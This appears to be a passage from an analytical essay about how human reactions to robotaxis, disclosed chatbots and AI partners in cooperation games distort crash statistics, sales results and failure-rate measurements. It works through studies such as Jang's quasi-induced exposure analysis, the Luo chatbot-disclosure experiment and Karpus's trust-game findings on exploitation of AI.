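Jang compared the mix of crash types among automated vehicles with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method doesn't require mileage, so his study can cover every company that files federal reports. He used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the national sample's categories. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on which crashes he included. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56.

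However, a crash type's share of all crashes does not show how often it happens. Motorcycle crashes make up about 4% of the injury crashes in both Waymo's record and its benchmark, even though Waymo's rate of them is 82% lower than the benchmark's. Anything that makes people hit robotaxis from behind more often will also shrink the share of every other crash type.

For rear-end crashes, Jang goes further with a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. It uses the vehicles that other drivers hit as a stand-in for miles driven. The reasoning runs as follows:

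1. A driver who runs into the car ahead doesn't choose it. It is whichever car happens to be there.
2. The struck cars are therefore close to a random sample of the traffic, and a group of cars that drives twice as many miles will get struck twice as often.
3. For each group, divide the number of times its cars struck another vehicle by the number of times another vehicle struck them. The miles cancel out.
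4. Compare the result for automated cars with the result for human drivers, which is 1, because each crash between two of them has one striking and one struck car.

Jang got a ratio of 0.121 for automated cars, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23, which means that automated cars ran into someone else from behind about 12 times for every 100 times that someone ran into them from behind. If the assumption in step 2 holds, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead at about 12% of the human rate.

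Jang took these roles from a federal data field that records where each vehicle was hit, because the companies' own descriptions were less reliable for this purpose. Of 26 crashes recorded in that field as an automated car striking another vehicle, the language model classified only 7 the same way from the description. Its instructions were to consider only the point of contact, but its answers still tended to follow the company's account.

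Step 2 fails if people react to automated cars. Let k be the rate per mile at which others hit automated cars from behind, divided by the rate at which they hit human-driven ones. Then

automated striking rate / human striking rate = 0.121 × k

The method assumes that people hit automated cars from behind as often as they hit other cars, so k is 1. If caution cuts those hits by 40%, k is 0.6 and the true figure is 0.073, so automated cars hit others even less often than the method suggests. If abrupt braking or exploitation doubles those hits, k is 2 and the true figure is 0.242. The difference would disappear only if people hit automated cars from behind 8.3 times as often as other cars, or 4.3 times as often at the upper end of the confidence interval. Even for the early California test cars, the ratio was far lower.

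Jang's check on the assumption is less convincing. He reasoned that if the automated cars' driving style were causing people to hit them, they should be stationary at impact unusually often in rear-end crashes, as they are in other types of crash. In same-direction sideswipes, for example, the automated car was stationary in 64.7% of cases and the human-driven one in 6.3%. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was stationary less often than the human-driven one (52.1% against 64.6%), so he found no sign of the bias.

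But a car that brakes abruptly may get hit while it is still slowing down, which would make it stationary at impact less often, as the data show. The check also compares proportions rather than rates, so if drivers hit both moving and stationary robotaxis twice as often as other cars, the share of stationary ones would stay the same. It also cannot detect caution, because a driver who keeps extra distance and doesn't crash does not appear in the data.

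Researchers can estimate k directly when they know the mileage. Teoh and colleagues' figure of 40% fewer hits from behind implies a k of 0.60 for Waymo, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.03. Applying quasi-induced exposure to their 2 striking and 13 struck cars would give 2/13, or 0.154, whereas the rate per mile gives 0.09. On these few crashes, quasi-induced exposure makes Waymo's cars look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the error that Jang considered.

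Even if we knew k, Jang's ratio would not isolate the software's skill. How often a robotaxi hits the car ahead depends partly on how closely people cut in front of it, so people's reactions affect both the numerator and the denominator.

### How strong the reactions would have to be

Nobody has measured how many crashes people's reactions to robotaxis cause or prevent, but one can calculate how large the effect would have to be to explain Waymo's results on its own. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, so people's caution around its cars would have to cut crashes by a factor of 5.6 (5.5 using the figures through March). For intersection crashes, the factor would have to be 27. A factor of 1.67 would explain the 40% fall in hits from behind reported by Teoh and colleagues, and 1.1 would explain the 10% fall in the rough split of Waymo's injury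 crashes.

The table estimates what two of these results would be if nobody could recognize the cars. It divides each observed rate by the assumed effect of people's reactions.

| Assumed effect of reactions on crashes | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | Hits from behind, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Halve them | 64% lower | 20% higher |
| Cut them by a quarter | 76% lower | 20% lower |
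| None | 82% lower | 40% lower |
| Raise them by half | 88% lower | 60% lower |

Most of the reactions researchers have measured are closer to the smaller of these requirements. In Maryland, tailgating was 1.4 times as common when the car's sign read "Automation OFF" as when it read "Automation ON", and only 1.1 times as common when the car was unmarked as when the sign read "Automation ON". On real roads, drivers cut in at a shorter median distance in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human-driven vehicles. If this affects crashes at all, it would tend to make the robotaxi's record worse.

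But crashes need not change in proportion to close following and cut-ins. If every rear-end crash came from a tailgater and each tailgater remained equally dangerous, reducing tailgating by a factor of 1.4 would reduce rear-end crashes by the same factor. Crashes could fall much further if the drivers who back off are the most dangerous ones, but might hardly fall if they are attentive drivers who would have braked in time anyway. A 1.67-fold effect on hits from behind is therefore plausible but unproven. A 5.6-fold effect on all injury crashes would require people to change their behavior around robotaxis far more than any of these experiments suggests they do.

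Reactions could also combine with other errors. As a deliberately harsh test, suppose that caution cuts all injury crashes by a factor of 1.67 and that human drivers report every injury crash to the police, which removes the need for Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Suppose also that a fleet with someone in every car would have 1.56 times as many injury crashes, based on comparing Jang's occupied driverless crashes with all his driverless crashes. Waymo's 5.6-fold advantage would then shrink to about 1.5-fold, which still means a rate about a third lower than human drivers'. But the size of the advantage would depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has checked.

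Crashes in which a robotaxi is hit from behind matter most for a forecast. Suppose that they account for about 76 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, and that other drivers' caution around the cars prevents about 76 more. If those drivers got used to the cars and stopped being careful, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.95 injury crashes per million miles. That would still be 75% below the human benchmark, but a city's injury crashes involving robotaxis would rise by about 42% with no change in the software.

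## Chatbots that say they are machines

People recognize a robotaxi by its sensors, but a good chatbot can pass for a person on the telephone. Researchers can therefore isolate a reaction effect by adding a *disclosure*, a sentence that tells people they are dealing with a machine, and leaving the rest of the chatbot's script unchanged.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Each customer was randomly assigned to a sales call from an inexperienced worker, a proficient worker or a chatbot. Some customers never learned that the caller was a chatbot, while others learned it at the start, after the conversation, or only after they had decided whether to buy (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, 2019). The chatbot was a scripted voice system that predated modern language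 models, and the human callers followed a similarly tight structure.

When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut the purchase rate by 79.7%. In the number of calls the undisclosed chatbot needed to make 100 sales, inexperienced workers would make about 25 and the chatbot that disclosed first would make about 20. A manager who saw only the disclosed calls would think the chatbot was worse at selling than inexperienced workers, although it matched proficient ones when customers took it for a person.

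Disclosure reduced purchases less when it came later. Customers who were told after deciding could not have taken it into account, so that condition mainly serves as a check. Customers who were told between the conversation and the decision could still refuse on principle to buy from a machine, yet their purchase rates were significantly higher than those of customers told at the start. Many customers seem to have objected more to listening to a machine than to buying from one.

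Early disclosure also made calls substantially shorter, and some customers hung up early. But the fall in purchases remained when Luo and colleagues accounted for hang-ups and unanswered calls, so hang-ups alone don't explain it.

Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to customers judging the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Sisodiya (2025), in *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*, a student's analysis of the experiment, reports that the researchers surveyed customers after the calls and analyzed the recordings, in which the undisclosed chatbot appeared as knowledgeable and empathetic as proficient workers. The customers' low opinion of the disclosed chatbot was therefore a prejudice. It's less certain that this opinion caused the lost sales. A customer who has just hung up on a chatbot may call it ignorant to justify hanging up, and a shorter call gives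 the chatbot less time to show what it knows.

Customers with experience of AI were less put off by the disclosure. This fits a novelty effect, but experience was not randomly assigned, and people who seek out AI may have liked it from the start.

### Truck drivers who stayed on the line

A later experiment shows how dropouts can affect a company's data. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers on the Chinese platform YunYou Freight to calls from different versions of a voice chatbot that offered them loads. The plain version introduced itself as a dispatcher. Another began by saying it was an AI customer service agent. Others added human-like interjections ("well") and fillers ("that, uh"), with or without the disclosure.

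The table gives approximate shares, calculated from the regressions in Xu, Dai and Yan's *Online Appendix to “Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design”*. "Interested" means the driver showed at least some willingness to take the load.

| Version of the chatbot | Responded | Interested, among all drivers | Interested, among those who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 35% | 42% |
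| Plain, disclosed | 74% | 36% | 49% |
| Human-like speech | 92% | 49% | 53% |
| Human-like speech, disclosed | 87% | 50% | 58% |

Disclosure cut the response rate of the plain version by 11 percentage points, but the share of all drivers who were interested hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who dropped out on hearing "AI" would have turned down the load anyway. Interest among those who responded rose from 42% to 49% because fewer uninterested drivers remained. An analyst who saw only the conversations that took place would credit the disclosure with a 7-point improvement that it probably did not cause.

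This penalty is much milder than the one in the 2019 experiment, and the task may explain some of the difference. A driver needs loads and commits to nothing on the phone, since the chatbot tells him that someone will discuss the price later, whereas the financial company's customers had to decide whether to buy.

Novelty did not seem to explain the reaction of the platform's drivers. Xu and colleagues ran a check on 7,853 drivers to rule it out, and disclosure cut responses by almost the same amount, 11.3 points.

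The chatbot's way of talking, a conduct effect, mattered more to the platform's results than disclosure did. Human-like speech raised interest by about 13 points, far more than disclosure raised or lowered it, and halved the loss of responses from disclosure. Some drivers in the comparison group, who heard no disclosure, may have guessed that they were talking to a machine. If so, the experiment understates the effect of recognition.

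### Labels that tell people what they already know

In recent experiments with text chatbots, almost everyone may be in that position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a language model that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The preregistered test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

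However, 98–99% of participants in every group said afterward that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The experiment shows that the label made little difference, but it can't show how recognizing a chatbot affects people, because almost everyone recognized it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite more direct evidence from Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that dialogue with a language model was about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

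A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points, and they argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. Like the Delft drivers who gave recognizable assertive cars more room, these participants responded to what they had learned about how the system was likely to behave, while knowing only that it was automated changed little.

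Other recent studies find no penalty either:

- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on 2,610 people who used a chatbot built to flatter them. One banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), an AI label on a discussion bot made no significant difference to how many distinct arguments people expressed.
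- *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked people to decide how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Those who got advice knew whether it came from a person or a language model. They preferred the AI's advice, though neither adviser changed what they gave.

Disclosure can even increase engagement. For *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng posted shampoo advertisements on the Chinese social network Weibo in June and July 2023. Stating that ChatGPT had written an advertisement raised the number of clicks and other responses by 48.1%, compared with the same text without the statement. The researchers attribute this mainly to attention, since people clicked to see the full text more than they clicked "like". The effect resembles the long looks at the marked car in Maryland, and may fade as AI writing becomes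 common.

### Why the 2019 penalty was so large

Better software can explain only part of the change since 2019, because Luo and colleagues' chatbot was already as good as a proficient worker at its narrow task. Customers in 2019 expected a machine to be bad, but hundreds of millions of people have since used one that converses well.

The freedom to leave a conversation may matter as much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two exchanges before moving on, and they warn that people could ignore a real campaign. Someone who gets an unwanted sales call can hang up, and may find it easier to hang up on a machine than on a person.

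A large field experiment suggests that people who have a reason to keep talking to an AI agent mostly do so. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) covers about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, who were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent based on a language model, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was AI, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Of the applicants assigned to the agent, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, and the two groups rated the experience about equally highly. Only 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to AI. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* gives that figure as 3.2%.

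The agent also interviewed differently, covering more topics and drawing out more information relevant to hiring, so the study did not test disclosure alone. A reaction against AI could have lowered the offer rate while better interviewing raised it by more. Jabarian and Henkel also cite a study by Choi and colleagues (2025) in which AI was less effective than people at collecting debts by phone. Unlike job applicants, who want the conversation to succeed, debtors would probably rather avoid it.

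### Candor, lies and rudeness

When people know they are talking to a machine, what they say also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. The evidence leans toward people being more candid with a machine than with a human about embarrassing subjects. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) refers to long-standing research in which people gave less biased answers to sensitive questions when no human interviewer was involved. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which most respondents were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human, particularly about sensitive topics, but describes the question as unsettled.

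People are not more candid with machines about every subject. The truck drivers were slightly less likely to volunteer information after being told they were talking to a machine, though the difference was not statistically significant. Human-like fillers made them about 11 percentage points more likely to volunteer information. Drivers have little reason to be ashamed of where their trucks are, so they gain nothing from the absence of a human listener. The American Marketing Association's *Do we reveal more or less about ourselves* (2022) also concludes that speaking to technology can make people disclose either more or less.

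People also lie more to machines when they can gain from it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes experiments by Cohn and colleagues (2022), who found that people cheated more when dealing with a machine than with a person, whether or not the machine had human-like features. Those who intended to cheat also tended to prefer the machine. This is probably because people worry less about how they look to a machine and see it as having less agency. Worrying less about being judged could also explain candor, since it makes it easier to admit an embarrassing truth as well as to tell a profitable lie. People may instead lie less to a machine if they think it is better than a person at catching lies.

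The claim that people are ruder to a known chatbot is weaker. Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020) reports that customers have "no problem being brash and rude" to one. But the article describes the 2019 sales experiment, whose published finding is that customers were curt and their calls were shorter. A curt customer may just be busy, so this is poor evidence of insults or abuse.

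### From conversations to failure rates

These experiments measured sales, attitudes and what people were willing to say. None of them measured harm, so applying their results to chatbot safety is an inference.

Hang-ups are the simplest case. *AI Telephone Surveying* cites an older comparison in which 24% of people broke off a phone survey with an automated voice, compared with 2% with a human interviewer. Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 0.5% of its turns, and that conversations last 10 turns when it doesn't say it is a machine. When it does say so, suppose a quarter of people leave after 2 turns and the rest stay for all 10.

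| Invented example | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turns | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 40 |
| Per 1,000 conversations | 50 | 40 |
| Per 1,000 turns | 5 | 5 |

The rate per conversation falls by 20% although the chatbot is no safer. Counting per turn corrects for this here only because every turn is equally risky. If the failure rate were 0.2% in the first five turns and 0.8% in the last five, the undisclosed chatbot would still produce 50 harmful answers. The disclosed one would produce 38.5, and its rate per turn would drop to 4.8 per 1,000, because fewer people reach the riskier turns. An analyst would then have to compare failure rates at the same turn number in each set of logs.

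Even that comparison assumes that similar people reach the tenth turn in both sets, which the evidence from the truck drivers suggests is unlikely. If skeptics leave a medical chatbot when they learn what it is, those who remain may be more inclined to believe a wrong answer and less inclined to report it. The log would then contain fewer complaints even though each error did more harm. Giving people a choice can also affect who uses a chatbot. In the hiring experiment, 78% of applicants who could choose took the AI interviewer, and they had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a human. A chatbot that attracts people who struggle to explain a problem will probably fail more often than one that serves a random sample.

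A short conversation can also be a failure. If someone in a crisis hangs up because a machine answered, she gets no help, but a count of harmful answers won't include that failure.

People's greater candor with a known chatbot increases its recorded failures. Suppose that 1% of people mention suicidal thoughts to what they believe is a human adviser and 2% do so to a known chatbot. If the chatbot mishandles 10% of those conversations and 0.1% of all others, its failure rate is about 0.3%, compared with about 0.2% if people spoke to it as they do to a person. It may still be doing good, because the extra people might otherwise have told nobody. A human helpline has no record of the callers who kept quiet, so comparing its logs with the chatbot's would make the chatbot look worse simply because more people disclosed suicidal thoughts to it.

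Lies have a similar effect on the count of failures. A chatbot that gives bad advice because a user lied about his age has failed, but a human adviser might have heard fewer such lies. If the service lets people choose between the two, those who plan to lie may pick the chatbot, which would worsen its record even if nobody lied more than before.

People may also test a system once they know it is a machine, as some pedestrians did with the vehicle in Lincoln. Participants who read the persuasive chatbot's instructions sent an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group without a label, so a warning can prolong a conversation as well as end it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not count attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. Such attempts would add failures to the log, often without hurting anyone. A person who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice for fun is unlikely to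 follow it, but someone else could trigger the same failure by accident or exploit it on purpose.

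## Cooperation games with a partner known to be a machine

The chatbot experiments recorded whether people bought something, hung up or told the truth, but most of them did not measure whether people gained at the machine's expense. Researchers study that with simple games played for money. The best known is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each decide to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Several of the experiments below use these payoffs, in points that convert to cash:

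| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | Player 70, partner 70 | Player 0, partner 100 |
| Player defects | Player 100, partner 0 | Player 30, partner 30 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does (100 instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, 30 instead of 0 if the partner defects). But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 30 instead of the 70 they would get if both cooperated. A player may defect to protect herself from a partner she expects to defect, or to exploit one she expects to cooperate. To tell these motives apart, many researchers also ask players to predict the partner's choice.

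Games also make it easy to isolate a reaction effect, because a researcher can have the same program play the same moves in every session but tell one player that the partner is a person and another that it is a machine.

### A bot that did better when people thought it was human

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. About half played with another person and half with a program called S++. In each half, some participants were told correctly whether their partner was a person or a program, and the others were told the opposite.

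*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes S++, a program that chooses from a set of strategies. It estimates the most that each strategy could earn and keeps those that could reach its *aspiration level*, the payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It follows one of them for several rounds, then adjusts the aspiration level according to what it earned. In the paper's experiments, which hid the partner's identity, people and S++ cooperated about as often as two people did.

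In the 2019 experiment, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with humans, averaged over whether the partner was labeled a bot or a human. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed that the partner was a bot, so the bot got more cooperation than real people did only when participants took it for a person, and got less when they knew it was a bot. The disclosed bot caught up only late in the game, because cooperation between humans had declined by then.

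The researchers also told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who were told only that it was a bot.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the gap as a prior bias against bots. But in the first round, before anyone had seen the partner move, the label made no statistically significant difference. It made a significant difference in the second and third rounds, when they controlled for how often the partner had cooperated so far. The label may therefore have affected how people responded to the partner's moves more than it affected their first impression.

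Later rounds are harder to interpret because S++ adapts. When people defected more against the disclosed bot, its aspiration level fell further, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The gap after 50 rounds combines people's reaction to the label with the bot's response to that reaction. The same could happen to any deployed system that learns from its users, and an evaluator comparing its behavior before and after disclosure might wrongly conclude that someone had made the software worse.

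### Expecting cooperation but not returning it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to be kind and see a chance to profit. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations in nine experiments with workers on an American online labor platform. Each participant met a partner only once. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role, and in the first experiments participants read that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

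The clearest result comes from the trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. The second player knows that her partner has already cooperated. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split with a human partner and 34% did with an AI. They had not expected the AI to be less cooperative, since 83% had predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human.

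The table shows cooperation rates in all five games. In the reciprocity game, which the researchers designed themselves, the partner first takes a risk that can benefit only the participant.

| Game | Situation when the participant chooses | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | Partner has already cooperated | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, last move | Partner has already taken a risk to be kind | 43% | 22% |
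| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner's choice unknown | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Partner's choice unknown, and both get nothing if both defect | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | Partner's choice unknown, and defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating | 86% | 80% |

The difference in the stag hunt was not statistically significant. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than she would have by cooperating. Few people gave up money to beat a machine, though they did treat the AI worse when doing so earned them more.

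The results for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are less secure than they look. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The trust game result is strong enough to be significant under either test.

Exploitation was most common when it carried no risk. The second player in the trust game cannot lose by being selfish, much as a pedestrian in the crosswalk game loses nothing by stepping out if the car is certain to stop. In chicken, the closest of the five games to a conflict over who goes first in traffic, a player who wrongly counts on the partner to give way ends up with nothing. In follow-up experiments with 636 more people, participants still exploited the AI in the trust game, but in chicken they cooperated with it more than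 before. The researchers attribute this change partly to less exploitation and partly to people being more averse to risk during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Guilt and a comparison with Japan

Guilt may explain why people return a person's kindness but not a machine's. In the reciprocity game, participants who took everything from a kind partner reported feeling significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* summarizes brain imaging studies that are consistent with this. When people played against machines rather than humans, brain areas linked to working out what others are thinking were less active. An area linked to negative emotion also responded less to unfair offers from a machine.

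Karpus and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people cooperate partly to repay a partner's sacrifice with their own. A person who cooperates has resisted a temptation, whereas a machine may seem only to have followed its program, so people feel they owe it nothing. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe this as an unequal obligation, in which people expect the machine to cooperate but feel less bound to reciprocate.

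The guilt comparison uses only answers that exploiters gave after the game. It probably leaves out people who would have felt very guilty, because they cooperated instead. Low guilt could have led people to exploit the AI, or they could have played down their guilt after taking the money.

A later comparison between countries fits the guilt explanation but doesn't prove it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) reports how 600 people in Japan played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compares them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. In the trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, a far smaller gap than the American one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese rates were 41% and 42%. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average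 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

The paper's abstract describes exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they observed. The data better support a weaker effect in Japan than in the United States, though that difference was statistically significant in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

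The samples also came from different platforms and times. All the Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, during the pandemic, which might have made people more cooperative. But Americans still exploited the AI when the researchers repeated the trust game during the pandemic, so timing alone probably does not explain the difference.

### Exploitation hidden in an average

Researchers call people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans the *machine penalty*. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 studies comparing human and artificial partners and found that people behaved less prosocially toward the artificial ones. However, individual studies since 2024 range from finding a clear effect of labeling a partner as a machine to finding none.

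In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), 402 people in the United Kingdom played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners labeled human or AI. A random draw chose every partner's move. Participants cooperated 52% of the time with partners labeled human and 49% with those labeled AI, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.138). But among those who defected against partners labeled AI, 40.6% were exploiting them, meaning they expected the partner to cooperate, compared with 29.5% for partners labeled human.

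Those percentages apply only to the people who defected. The table below gives shares of all choices, calculated from the published figures of this study and the American one.

| Choice in the prisoner's dilemma | US, human | US, AI | UK, human | UK, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 49% | 36% | 52% | 49% |
| Defected, expecting cooperation (exploitation) | 17% | 24% | 14% | 21% |
| Defected, expecting defection (distrust) | 34% | 41% | 34% | 30% |

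The US and British studies seem to disagree about whether people treat AI worse, but exploitation rose by about 7 percentage points in both. Distrust rose by about 7 points in the United States and fell by about 4 in the United Kingdom. In the British study, the fall in distrust offset much of the extra exploitation, so a safety analyst who looked only at the overall cooperation rate would miss the rise in exploitation. With only about 100 Americans per group, the US figures are imprecise, and the rise in exploitation there could be due to chance.

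Bazazi and colleagues think the overall rates were similar because they gave every partner a gender label, which made the AI seem more human. They base this explanation on comparisons with other studies and did not test it by removing the gender labels. Participants cooperated 62% of the time with humans and 55% with AI when partners were labeled female, and 39% and 40% when partners were labeled male. Some participants may also have suspected that the "humans" they met in quick succession were not real, which would make the human and AI labels more alike.

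### Groups, repeated play and conversation

The label also seems to matter less when people can't tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played ten rounds in groups of three humans and one bot. The researchers introduced the bot as either a human or an AI. In each round, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Players saw only the group's total.

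People's contributions followed their own and their group's contributions in the previous round. The bot's label made no significant difference, and the researchers used a test they had not planned in advance to rule out an effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction. Forty-four participants doubted that their group was as described, but excluding them did not change the main findings.

Mutzner and colleagues argue that people have little reason to single out the AI because group totals hide what each member does. The payoffs also make it impossible to hold back from the AI alone. A player who contributes a token ends up 0.625 tokens worse off and gives 0.375 to each of the three others, two of whom are human whichever label the bot has. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people act when their only partner is a machine.

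The label again affected cooperation when people did face one partner at a time and saw its moves. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each played 50 rounds against each of three partners, described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, but people's cooperation rates differed significantly by label. The model received each player's choices and could adapt to them, so, as with S++, its moves may have differed between labels.

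Repeated play can make exploiting a partner earn less than cooperating. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a series of prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, for an average of five rounds. Each player earned 30 points per round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. If the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the player's last move, a player who always cooperates earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points. A player who always defects earns 37 in the first round and then 17 per round for an average of four more rounds, or 105 points on average.

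The AI partner, GPT-5.2, played roughly this way, yet people cooperated in only 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it. A single chat before each series raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI. This difference was at the edge of statistical significance and was no longer detectable in the last three of the seven series.

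Anwar and Georgalos therefore find no machine penalty when people can talk to the AI. But they had no group of humans playing each other without chat, so they can't tell whether the 49% is below the human rate under the same conditions. The comparison with chat also doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because GPT-5.2 and human partners behaved differently. The AI rarely defected first, and when cooperation broke down, the human was almost always responsible.

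*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (April 2026) reports an experiment in which participants exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds and always knew whether that partner was a human or a language model. They cooperated about as much with agents designed to act fairly as with humans, but significantly less with selfish agents and with agents designed to cooperate. Since participants knew that all these agents were machines, the differences between agents came from how the agents behaved, not from disclosure. An AI that is reliably generous may thus draw out less cooperation than one that is fair.

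### Who receives the machine's winnings

A machine has no use for money, so taking points from it may seem harmless. According to *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023), participants believed that bots are programmed to act as if they want money, but not that they actually want it. These beliefs let players make sense of the games but give them no reason to care whether the bot loses.

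People have a reason to be generous to a machine if a human receives its earnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that the instructions in more than 160 earlier studies differed widely in what they told participants about the machine's payoff. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous to a machine, and more likely to return its kindness, when they knew a human would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. When the instructions did not mention the machine's payoff, participants showed little concern for it.

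People may treat an AI better only when its winnings go to a particular person. In some of the 2021 follow-up experiments, the AI earned money for an institution, and participants still exploited it in the trust game. Nobody received the AI's winnings in the Japanese study or the American experiments it was compared with, so the American gap may be larger than it would be for a system that visibly serves someone. If so, a driver might cut off an empty robotaxi more readily than one carrying a passenger, even though both have the same markings and software.

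### From small stakes to safety tests

In the American trust game, a point was worth 2 cents, so a second player who exploited her partner gained 60 cents and cost the partner $1.40. Whether people would behave the same way with a large sum or someone's physical safety at stake depends on who bears the risk. If the exploiter can be hurt, as a driver who cuts off a robotaxi can, more danger should make people more careful. If only the system's owner can lose, a larger prize makes exploitation more tempting. If an identifiable person could be harmed, guilt may hold people back, as it does in games between humans.

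The evidence connecting the games to traffic is indirect. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite a study in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than human-driven ones, but it measured attitudes rather than driving behavior. In the Lincoln pedestrian experiment, a few people deliberately tested the vehicle, trusting a researcher to stop it. In the simulated overtaking experiment, where misjudging the oncoming car meant a head-on collision, believing that the car was automated made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that people exploit machines mainly when it seems safe, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish it. None of them tested the same people in a money game and on the road, so they can't show whether the people who exploit an AI for 60 cents are also the ones who cut off robotaxis.

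Karpus and colleagues call for more research before anyone applies their findings outside economic games. If a company tests an agent on people who think they are dealing with a person, then discloses that it is an AI when deploying it, more people may exploit the agent than the test suggested, though it is less clear how many more.

To see how much the choice of game matters, suppose an agent fails in 2% of encounters with someone who exploits it and 0.1% of all others. With the shares from the British prisoner's dilemma (14% exploitation before disclosure and 21% after), the failure rate would rise by roughly a third, from about 0.37% to 0.50%. With the shares from the American trust game (25% and 66%), it would more than double, from about 0.58% to 1.35%. An analyst would need to know which game the deployment resembles, and especially whether people can see that the system has already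 committed to cooperating. Customers who bargain with an AI seller may be able to tell that it has made a concession, while drivers at an intersection often have to guess.

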